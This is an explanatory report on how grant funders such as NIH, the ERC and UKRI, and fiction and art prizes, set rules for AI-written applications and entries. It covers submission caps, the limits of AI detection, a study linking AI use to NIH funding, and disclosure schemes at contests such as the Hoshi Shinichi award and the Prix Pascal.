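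Experts also disagree about proposals. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The average correlation was 0.24 between reviewers' scores and 0.38 between panel members' scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. At 0.24, one reviewer's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in another's. A weak AI-written proposal could therefore get a good score partly by luck.

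Panels can partly protect themselves by asking for evidence that a project is ready to start, since a language model can write a plausible timetable but cannot supply real data from a pilot study. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) illustrates the drawback of relying on readiness by comparing a study of AI news systems in a small language, which has no dataset yet, with a study of an English system whose author already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably find the English study more feasible, but if panels keep choosing that way, the small language stays poorly studied.

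### The NIH notice

In July 2025 NIH released notice NOT-OD-25-132, which covers applications due from 25 September that year. NIH (2025) said it had evidence that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It did not publish this evidence, name the investigators or say whether any of the applications won funding. Elsewhere in the notice, NIH said only that AI "may have" generated some of the applications. The claim is therefore closer to an allegation than an established case, and it doesn't show that AI work got past a panel.

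The notice introduced a limit, a rule on originality and a warning about penalties:

- NIH accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator.
- It does not regard an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed the whole or any section of it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) adds that the agency will not consider such applications, although applicants may use AI for limited help.
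- If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct inquiries in federally funded health research. It may at the same time refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) explains how NIH counts the six applications a scientist may submit each year. An application counts toward the limit for each principal investigator it names, sole or joint, but not for co-investigators or mentors. Training grants, conference grants and a few other types are exempt. Resubmissions count, so a scientist who resubmits three rejected proposals can submit only three new ones that year.

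### What NIH can enforce without detecting AI

NIH can enforce the limit with a database of names. The rule on originality requires it to find out how someone wrote an application.

| Measure | What NIH has to establish | Evidence of AI use needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Six applications a year | Who leads each application | No |
| Action over plagiarism or invented references | Whether text is copied or references exist | No |
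| Refusal of applications substantially developed by AI | How the applicant developed the application | Yes |
| Penalties for AI use after an award | How the applicant developed the application | Yes |

The limit is easy to enforce but fairly easy to get around. A laboratory could submit 40 AI-written applications a year with only seven scientists willing to lead them. Each would still have to put their name to the work and use up their own allowance, so mass submission is harder than it was when one person with a chatbot could do it alone.

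To enforce the originality rule, NIH says it will continue to use the latest detection technology. The notice doesn't name a detector, give an error rate or define "substantially developed". The error rate matters because NIH receives so many applications. Reed (2025) reports in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* that NIH expected nearly 100,000 in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. If people had written all of them, a detector would wrongly flag about 10 at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 1,000 at a rate of 1 in 100.

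NIH's rule is about whose ideas an application contains. As in the NeurIPS position paper track, even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not determine this. For example, it would not flag a scientist who took an idea from a chatbot and wrote it up by hand.

Some universities require applicants to vouch for their own applications. The University of California, San Francisco, requires principal investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section of the application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Like the Caine Prize's declarations, the certification mainly makes it harder to claim later not to have known the rule.

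Penalties after an award also allow time for other evidence to emerge, such as an admission, a colleague's complaint or saved chatbot conversations. But AI use alone may not count as research misconduct, since a proposal with real references and no copied text might involve no fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. NIH's power to suspend or end a grant may therefore matter more than a referral for misconduct.

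No enforcement case under NIH's AI rule appears to be public. The agency may still have enforced the rule, because unfunded applications are confidential and a refusal before review could leave no public record. Without public cases, outsiders cannot judge how accurately NIH identifies AI work or whether the threat of penalties has deterred anyone.

### Application numbers since the limit

Applications to NIH have kept rising. The agency reviewed a record 33,640 for its May 2026 advisory council meetings, apparently the first full round under the limit. By 8 September 2026, it had more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 meetings, before the deadlines for small businesses, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). To cope, most panels now discuss only 30 to 35% of applications instead of about half.

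The limit mainly guards against a few people submitting very large numbers of applications. It was unlikely to reduce the total by much, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If 13 of 1,000 applicants submitted eight applications each and the rest averaged 1.5, a limit of six would remove 26 of about 1,580 applications, or under 2%. If the same 13 people used AI to submit 40 each, it would remove 442 of about 2,000, or 22%.

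AI is only one possible reason for the increase. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026), a scientist who blogs as DrugMonkey reports that the share of applications NIH funded fell from about 20% to 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, largely because of a change in how it pays for multi-year grants, and that many well-rated proposals that missed out were then resubmitted. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), by the Association of American Medical Colleges, shows that the number of research project grants fell in 2025 and again in 2026.

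At a 20% success rate, a scientist needs five applications on average to win one grant. At 13%, the average is 7.7, more than the limit allows in a year. If each application succeeds independently, someone who submits six has about a 57% chance of winning at least one at the 13% rate, compared with 74% at the 20% rate. So even scientists who never use AI have a good reason to apply more often when success rates fall.

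The government shutdown of autumn 2025 added to the strain on reviewers. NIH cancelled and had to reschedule more than 370 review meetings covering over 24,000 applications. The rescheduling explains some of the crowding in early 2026, but not why so many new applications arrived afterwards.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers' own proposals in all fields, has an even stricter limit than NIH. Applicants can normally submit only one proposal a year, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. The main ERC grants also exclude people whose recent proposals scored low in the first stage of evaluation. As with NIH's limit, nobody has to judge whether a proposal used AI to apply these rules.

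Yet applications for the ERC's Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers, rose by 22.4% to 4,807 in 2025, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). The next year they rose by another 60.4% to 7,710, and the ERC expected to fund roughly 1 in 20, The Brussels Times reported in *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Since each person could submit only one proposal, nearly all of this growth must have come from more people applying.

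AI may have encouraged some applicants by making proposals easier to write. However, the latest call admitted researchers up to ten years after their PhD, according to Euresearch's *ERC Starting Grant 2027 Call Open and ERC 2027 Work Programme Published*. Earlier calls had generally stopped at seven, so many more people could apply.

### The Northwestern study

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) at Northwestern University examined how AI use relates to success with funders. Their study, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and in the journal *PNAS* in August. They obtained confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities. About 4,100 had gone to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine. The researchers also analysed the public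 summaries of 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards. All the projects had actual or requested start dates from 2021 to 2025.

They estimated AI use from the abstracts:

1. They took abstracts of awards that began in 2021, before ChatGPT, as examples of human writing.
2. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each abstract to bullet points and then expand the points into full text, which produced AI versions on the same subjects.
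3. They calculated how often each of a set of words appeared in the human sentences and in the AI ones.
4. For other abstracts, they calculated which mixture of human and AI sentences best explained the words that appeared.

The model treats the sentences as a mixture, *D*(*x*) = (1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*), where *P* describes human sentences, *Q* describes AI-modified ones, and α is the share that AI modified. For example, a word might appear in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI-modified ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a large collection, the best estimate from that word alone is α = 25%, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The actual method combines many words.

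This method works better for thousands of abstracts than for one, because a single abstract has only a few sentences. The estimates also depend on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5, so they may miss text from newer models that favor different words.

Estimated AI use was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply at both agencies. From 2023 to 2025, the abstracts formed two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another with an α of around 10 to 15%, or one or two sentences in a ten-sentence abstract.

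Qian and colleagues then measured how much each abstract differed from those the same agency had funded the year before. Software turned every abstract into a list of numbers representing its content, and the researchers calculated the average distance between each abstract's list and those from the previous year. They ranked the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more distinctive projects. They controlled for year, field and amount of money, and compared each scientist's proposals or awards with others by the same scientist. The table compares abstracts at the 75th percentile of estimated AI use with those at the 25th.

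| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 4 points lower | About 5 points lower |
| Chance that a proposal won funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant link |
| Publications from an award | About 5% more | No significant link |

The additional NIH publications were mostly ordinary ones, because the link was not statistically significant for highly cited papers.

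Qian and colleagues interpret the lower distinctiveness as ideas becoming more alike. The evidence for this is incomplete, because a model could make an abstract sound more typical without changing the project. Comparing the 2021 abstracts with their AI versions would show how far rewriting alone moves the score.

The link between AI use and success at NIH does not show that AI caused the success. Comparing proposals by the same scientist controls for lasting differences in ability between scientists, but not for other differences between the proposals. A scientist may put more work, including more AI editing, into their best idea. A resubmission may also contain more AI text because the applicant has revised it again, and may do better because it answers reviewers' earlier criticisms. Researchers could test the effect of AI itself by randomly assigning some applicants to get AI help.

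The NSF result also doesn't rule out that AI made a difference there. The sample had fewer than half as many proposals, and scientists who submitted only one add nothing to a comparison between proposals by the same person.

If AI did help applicants at NIH, it is unclear how. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may favour incremental projects that are easy to carry out, and that AI may help applicants fit this pattern. AI is less likely to have helped by making abstracts easier to read, because abstracts with more AI involvement had longer sentences or longer words. When the researchers removed 139 promotional words, their estimates of AI use hardly changed, but such words may still have influenced reviewers.

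The study doesn't show that applicants deceived reviewers. NIH's rule took effect in September 2025, and grants usually start months after the application, so the proposals almost certainly predate the rule. The data don't show whether applicants had disclosed their AI use or whether reviewers noticed it. AI traces in a tenth of an abstract could come from language editing, which NIH still allows. Reviewers may also have been right that the projects were good.

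### Rules at other funders

NIH is unusually strict with applicants. China's science ministry also bars applications that AI has substantially developed, Smith (2026) reports in *Funding Forward*. In its *Notice to Research Community*, NSF instead encourages applicants to describe how, and how much, they used AI. Applicants therefore have less reason to hide heavy AI use from NSF than from NIH, which may reject them if they admit it.

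The ERC treats AI much like help from another person. Its position (ERC, 2023, updated March 2026) accepts that researchers use either to suggest ideas, search the literature and revise text, but holds the author fully responsible for the result. Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban "unpoliceable" (Science|Business, *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*).

The charity Wellcome requires applicants to declare AI use, with some exceptions, in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*. In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, British funders recognise that AI can help neurodivergent researchers and reduce language barriers, but warn of risks to originality and confidentiality. SBRI Healthcare, which funds new health technology, promises in its *Acceptable use of AI in an SBRI Application Process* (2026) that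 disclosing AI use will not lower an applicant's score.

Funders are stricter with reviewers. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bans them from using generative AI for their critiques, mainly to keep applications confidential. NSF forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools it has not approved, because it cannot stop outside companies from recording or sharing the contents. Wellcome has a similar rule. The ERC's rules (2026) allow reviewers to use AI to improve the language of a report, but not to summarise a proposal, judge its merit or draft the evaluation.

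The ERC's rule is meant to protect confidential ideas and make reviewers do their own thinking. A model run on the funder's own computers could keep the ideas confidential, but it wouldn't make reviewers think for themselves. The AI-written reviews at machine learning conferences suggest that none of these rules is easy to enforce.

In 2026 CRANE, a network of cybersecurity academics, ran a grant call paid for by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder. CRANE used an AI tool to reject half the proposals before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE agreed after protests to look at all the applications again.

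Yusuf's study gives limited support for AI screening. The best of six models had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, slightly below the 0.24 between human reviewers. Its correlation with individual panel members was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. Yusuf thought AI might help identify the weakest proposals, but not replace the final panel. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

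UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* appeals to applicants' and assessors' honesty and openness. UKRI has more recently planned checks that do not depend on recognising AI text. It intends to work with research organisations to limit demand for popular calls, have applicants review one another's proposals in more of these calls, and use interviews for higher-risk awards. SBRI Healthcare already bans generative AI during live interviews. Interviews would be too slow to use for every application, as at TMLR. Nihar Shah needed 2.5 hours or more per paper there, and at that rate, interviews for all 33,640 applications in NIH's May 2026 round would take at least 84,000 hours.

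## Prizes that allow AI and ask entrants to disclose it

Some contest organisers allow AI, ask entrants what they used it for, and judge the result. Organisers then don't have to prove who wrote each sentence, and entrants have less reason to hide that they used AI. But organisers must still decide what entrants have to declare, whether judges see the declarations, and how to deal with false ones.

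### A label the judges did not understand

In 2022 the game designer Jason Allen won first prize for digital art by emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair. He had made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney and entered it as the work of "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The category was open to art made with digital technology. The two judges later said that they had not known Midjourney was an AI program, but that they would have given him the prize anyway.

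Allen's picture was therefore an undetected AI submission even though he had named the tool he used. Few people outside technology had heard of Midjourney at the time, so most would not have known from the name that it was an AI tool. A question on the entry form about whether AI had generated any of the picture would have been much clearer.

Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese award for new fiction, in January 2024. She disclosed her use of ChatGPT only after winning, and she kept the prize. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*, she told reporters that a small part of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* came word for word from the chatbot. *Award-Winning AI Literature* explains that she used its output for an AI character's replies.

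Kudan first estimated the chatbot's share at 5%, about seven times her corrected figure, though she had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Prizes that ask for a percentage should therefore expect rough answers even from honest writers.

### The Hoshi Shinichi award

The Japanese newspaper company Nikkei founded the Hoshi Shinichi award for science-inspired short fiction in 2013 and accepted entries by non-humans from the start. The award's rules require a non-human entrant to have a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact. The novelist Motoko Arai, a judge of the first edition, recalls on the award's website (2026) that AI fiction was still a fantasy at the time.

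Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission* (2016) describes a research team's 2016 report on its AI-generated entry. According to Dentsu-ho, a Nikkei executive said in 2018 that AI had written seven of that year's entries and that none of the seven had reached the final selection.

As ChatGPT spread, the organisers had the writer Kamome Ashizawa draft rules for AI-assisted entries, according to their November 2026 announcement. Ashizawa had won a prize in 2022 after making 101 stories with AI in three weeks. Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story, while AI generated most of the other hundred.

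In February 2026 Nikkei said it had counted 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-made, up from 93 of 1,657 (6%) the year before. The number of other entries rose only from 1,564 to 1,616, so AI-assisted stories accounted for 88% of the growth in entries. Some of the rise in AI-assisted stories could come from more writers admitting to AI use, and anyone who hid it would be among the 1,616.

Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI. *Award-Winning AI Literature* describes how they and an earlier winner used it.

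| Story | Prize | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| *The Last Painter*, Toh Katagiri | Excellence Award, 2025 | Organisers counted it as AI-assisted but did not say how. A fellow finalist says Katagiri claimed to have written every sentence |
| *Genome Tower*, Shamizui | Grand Prix, 2026 | Apparently only the name of a fictional disease |
| *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, En Shijima | Excellence Award, 2026 | Shijima said the work felt more like "choosing" than "writing" |
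| *Erinnerung*, Rino Takinouchi | Excellence Award, 2026 | ChatGPT produced the initial material. Takinouchi fixed its pronouns and logic, changed the title and ending, and added material on gene editing |

Nikkei's total of 491 therefore counts a story with one AI-invented name the same as one that began as AI-written text. It shows how many entries involved some AI, but not how much of the writing AI produced.

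If the four winners had been a random sample of all entries, the chance that at least three had used AI would be about 4%. It would be a little higher if the AI-assisted entries were concentrated in the general division, since the total includes a junior division. AI may have improved the stories, but better writers may also have been more willing to try it. Conscientious writers may have declared small uses that others considered too minor to mention, as may have happened with *Genome Tower*.

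The result is at least some evidence that an entrant can declare AI use and still win. It is weaker evidence that the judges were not prejudiced against AI, because they may not have seen the declarations before choosing the winners.

The next edition drew 2,725 entries, 29% more than the previous one. On 30 November 2026 the organisers announced that it would be the last, saying that the award had largely fulfilled its original role. They described accepting AI from the beginning as one of the award's distinctive features, and did not blame AI for the decision to end it.

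Other Japanese contests have also grown quickly. Entries to the publisher Hayakawa's science fiction contest rose from about 400 in a normal year to 1,012 in 2026, according to iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site summarising a Nikkei report. Someone at the publisher estimated that at least two or three in ten involved generative AI, though nobody could confirm this. That would be 200 to 300 entries, at most half of the increase of about 600, so either the estimate is too low or many more people also entered without AI.

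Disclosure does not reduce the cost of reading these entries. Nikkei expected that cost to rise by millions of yen a year at a prize that keeps receiving more entries. The Hoshi award limited each person to one entry in its 2026 edition, but the total number of entries still rose by 27%.

### AlphaPolis and Shueisha

An AI-generated web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' prize at the 2025 fantasy awards run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Zotomayor reports in *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* that AlphaPolis changed its guidelines on 18 November 2025 to exclude AI-generated works, then cancelled the planned book and manga versions of the novel. The publisher left the novel online and still listed it as a winner.

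Applying a new rule to an earlier winner gives future entrants a reason not to disclose their use of AI, though a publisher can reasonably decide not to print a book, especially if it is unsure who owns the rights. The winner said the decision was not a loss and planned to keep writing with AI. AlphaPolis offers writers an AI proofreading tool, so it does not object to all uses of AI.

Shueisha, the publisher of *Shonen Jump*, disqualified a manga in February 2026 while it was leading a contest for new artists. The artist had said on X that the manga used AI-generated images, according to Automaton West's *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga after it ranked no. 1*. The contest's staff said that the magazine offering the publishing deal did not accept AI-generated manga.

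### The Prix Pascal and a separate track in Jiangsu

On 21 October 2026, the day the publisher Boréal dropped Thélyson Orélien, three French technology entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, a prize only for AI-assisted fiction. They called it the first literary prize for books written with AI, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). It launched with no jury and no declared prize money.

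Entrants submit three items, according to the Prix Pascal's website (2026):

- a "seed" of about 4,000 characters that sets out the idea
- an anonymous, unpublished manuscript of 300,000 characters in French
- a technical file that declares the language model used and the agents or prompt.

The jury is not allowed to eliminate a book because of the tool its author chose. In their manifesto, the founders say they want to reward what an author decides, such as a book's form and constraints, rather than a machine's ability to produce text. They also argue that AI can help people with imaginative ideas who struggle to write because of poor schooling, illness or a language disorder.

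The rules leave some doubt about what the jury will reward. According to the website, the decision depends only on the quality of the work, but a new method of production is one of the two criteria in the manifesto. Entrants must describe that method precisely enough for another author to reuse it, which gives them a good reason to disclose in detail. However, a jury following the manifesto could reject an excellent novel written with a familiar method.

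The timetable is also tight. Entries close at the end of November, and the organisers plan to award the prize in December. A 300,000-character manuscript has about 50,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 330 hours to read 100 manuscripts of that length.

Dancey-Downs objects to the prize itself, calling it a dispiriting provocation at a time when writers are organising against machine-made novels. She also notes that the usual burden is strangely reversed, since entrants must show that a machine did the writing. Someone could write a novel alone and invent the prompts, much as Miles Astray entered a real photograph in an AI category. Rerunning the prompts would not prove who wrote the novel, because a model can produce a different text each time.

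Part of her objection is that AI companies trained their models on writers' books without permission, and disclosing AI use cannot change that. In October 2026 Britain's Society of Authors helped launch a charter for transparent and ethical uses of AI, but withdrew about a week later after a backlash from its members.

Jiangsu has a more developed separate category, a science fiction track for AI-assisted work. By 2026 it was being run with help from Fu Changyi, who in 2023 had not told his fellow judges that Shen Yang's story was made with AI. The track received more than 100 valid entries and gave 53 awards, Ziniu News reported in August. Entrants must submit a full report on how they used AI. Judges give up to 90 points for imagination, science, writing and theme, and up to 10 for following the AI rules.

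The track's first-prize winner had worked out the core of the story independently, then used AI to choose among ideas for the setting and check the plot's logic. Other entrants submitted hollow stories that AI had produced in one go. Fu admitted that no technical check could identify these perfectly, so the organisers relied on honest reports and on several judges reading each story.

### Whether honesty costs entrants a prize

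Declaring AI use could put judges off a story they would otherwise have liked. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans tested this by telling only some readers that AI had been used. Disclosure made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories, but it lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. Later experiments by the same team found that disclosure lowered ratings of creative writing more generally. The participants were not prize juries, who may be more careful or more hostile to AI.

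Even a small penalty can matter when the best entries are close in quality. It also changes whether honesty pays. Suppose that declaring AI use reduces an entrant's chance of winning by a fraction *d*, and that a winner who hides it has a probability *e* of being exposed and losing the prize. If the chance of winning without a declaration is *w*, the entrant's chance of winning and keeping the prize is

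- *w*(1 − *d*) with an honest declaration
- *w*(1 − *e*) with a false one.

Lying therefore gives an AI user a better chance of winning when the penalty for disclosure (*d*) is greater than the risk of exposure (*e*). If an entry would otherwise have a 10% chance of winning, a 30% penalty reduces that to 7% for an honest entrant, while a 20% risk of exposure reduces it to 8% for a liar. If judges treat declared entries equally, *d* is zero and honesty is the better choice whenever exposure is possible. Under a ban, *d* is 100%, so an AI user gains nothing by telling the truth. This calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which make many people honest anyway.

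Organisers can reduce the penalty by withholding declarations until judges have scored the entries, as the UCSB contest did. A jury that also scores how entrants used AI, as in Jiangsu, has to see the reports earlier.

False declarations are harder to deal with. The novelist Ran Satomi, who judged Kanazawa University's Chozen literary prize (2025), wrote that judges cannot catch every form of cheating and that he reads entries in good faith. That prize had no rule on AI, and he considered using it a grey area. A required declaration, like the Caine Prize's, would remove the grey area, but judges would still have to trust entrants to answer truthfully.

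### Where assistance ends

Even honest entrants may disagree about what "AI-assisted" means. In Japan, the city of Joetsu excluded only works made entirely with generative AI from its Ogawa Mimei prize for children's literature. According to UAEU's *Originality and Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence Use*, an arts award in the United Arab Emirates requires entrants to disclose AI use at every stage from idea to post-production, and its judges may disqualify work that relies "substantially" on AI without a clear creative contribution from the artist. In the Philippines, entrants to the F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award must submit drafts, notes or similar evidence of "predominantly human authorship", according to The Varsitarian's *2026 F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award adopts AI verification policy* (2026).

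The Joetsu rule would allow *Erinnerung*, because Takinouchi rewrote the machine's text and added to it. It is much less clear whether the story relied "substantially" on AI or was "predominantly" human. One judge might count the surviving AI sentences, while another might give more weight to the new ending. *Genome Tower* would probably pass all three tests, but the Emirati rule would still require its author to declare the invented name.

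Segye Ilbo (2026) reported in November that some South Korean newspapers restrict AI-assisted entries in their annual new-writer contests, while others ask writers to disclose the purpose and extent of their AI use.

Asking what AI did is more useful than asking whether a work is "AI-assisted". An entry form could ask separately about plot, first draft, revisions, translation and research. Judges would then know that one author had AI name a disease and another had it write a draft, without having to agree on one label for both.

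Organisers can also ask for evidence to support the answers. A 2026 Japanese contest for stories about life on the Moon allows AI but tells entrants to keep records of how they used it. The organisers may ask for them during judging and disqualify anyone who cannot supply or adequately explain them. That makes it harder to understate AI use in a declared entry, because saved conversations would show what the model wrote. But an entrant who hides AI use completely can say there are no records to keep.
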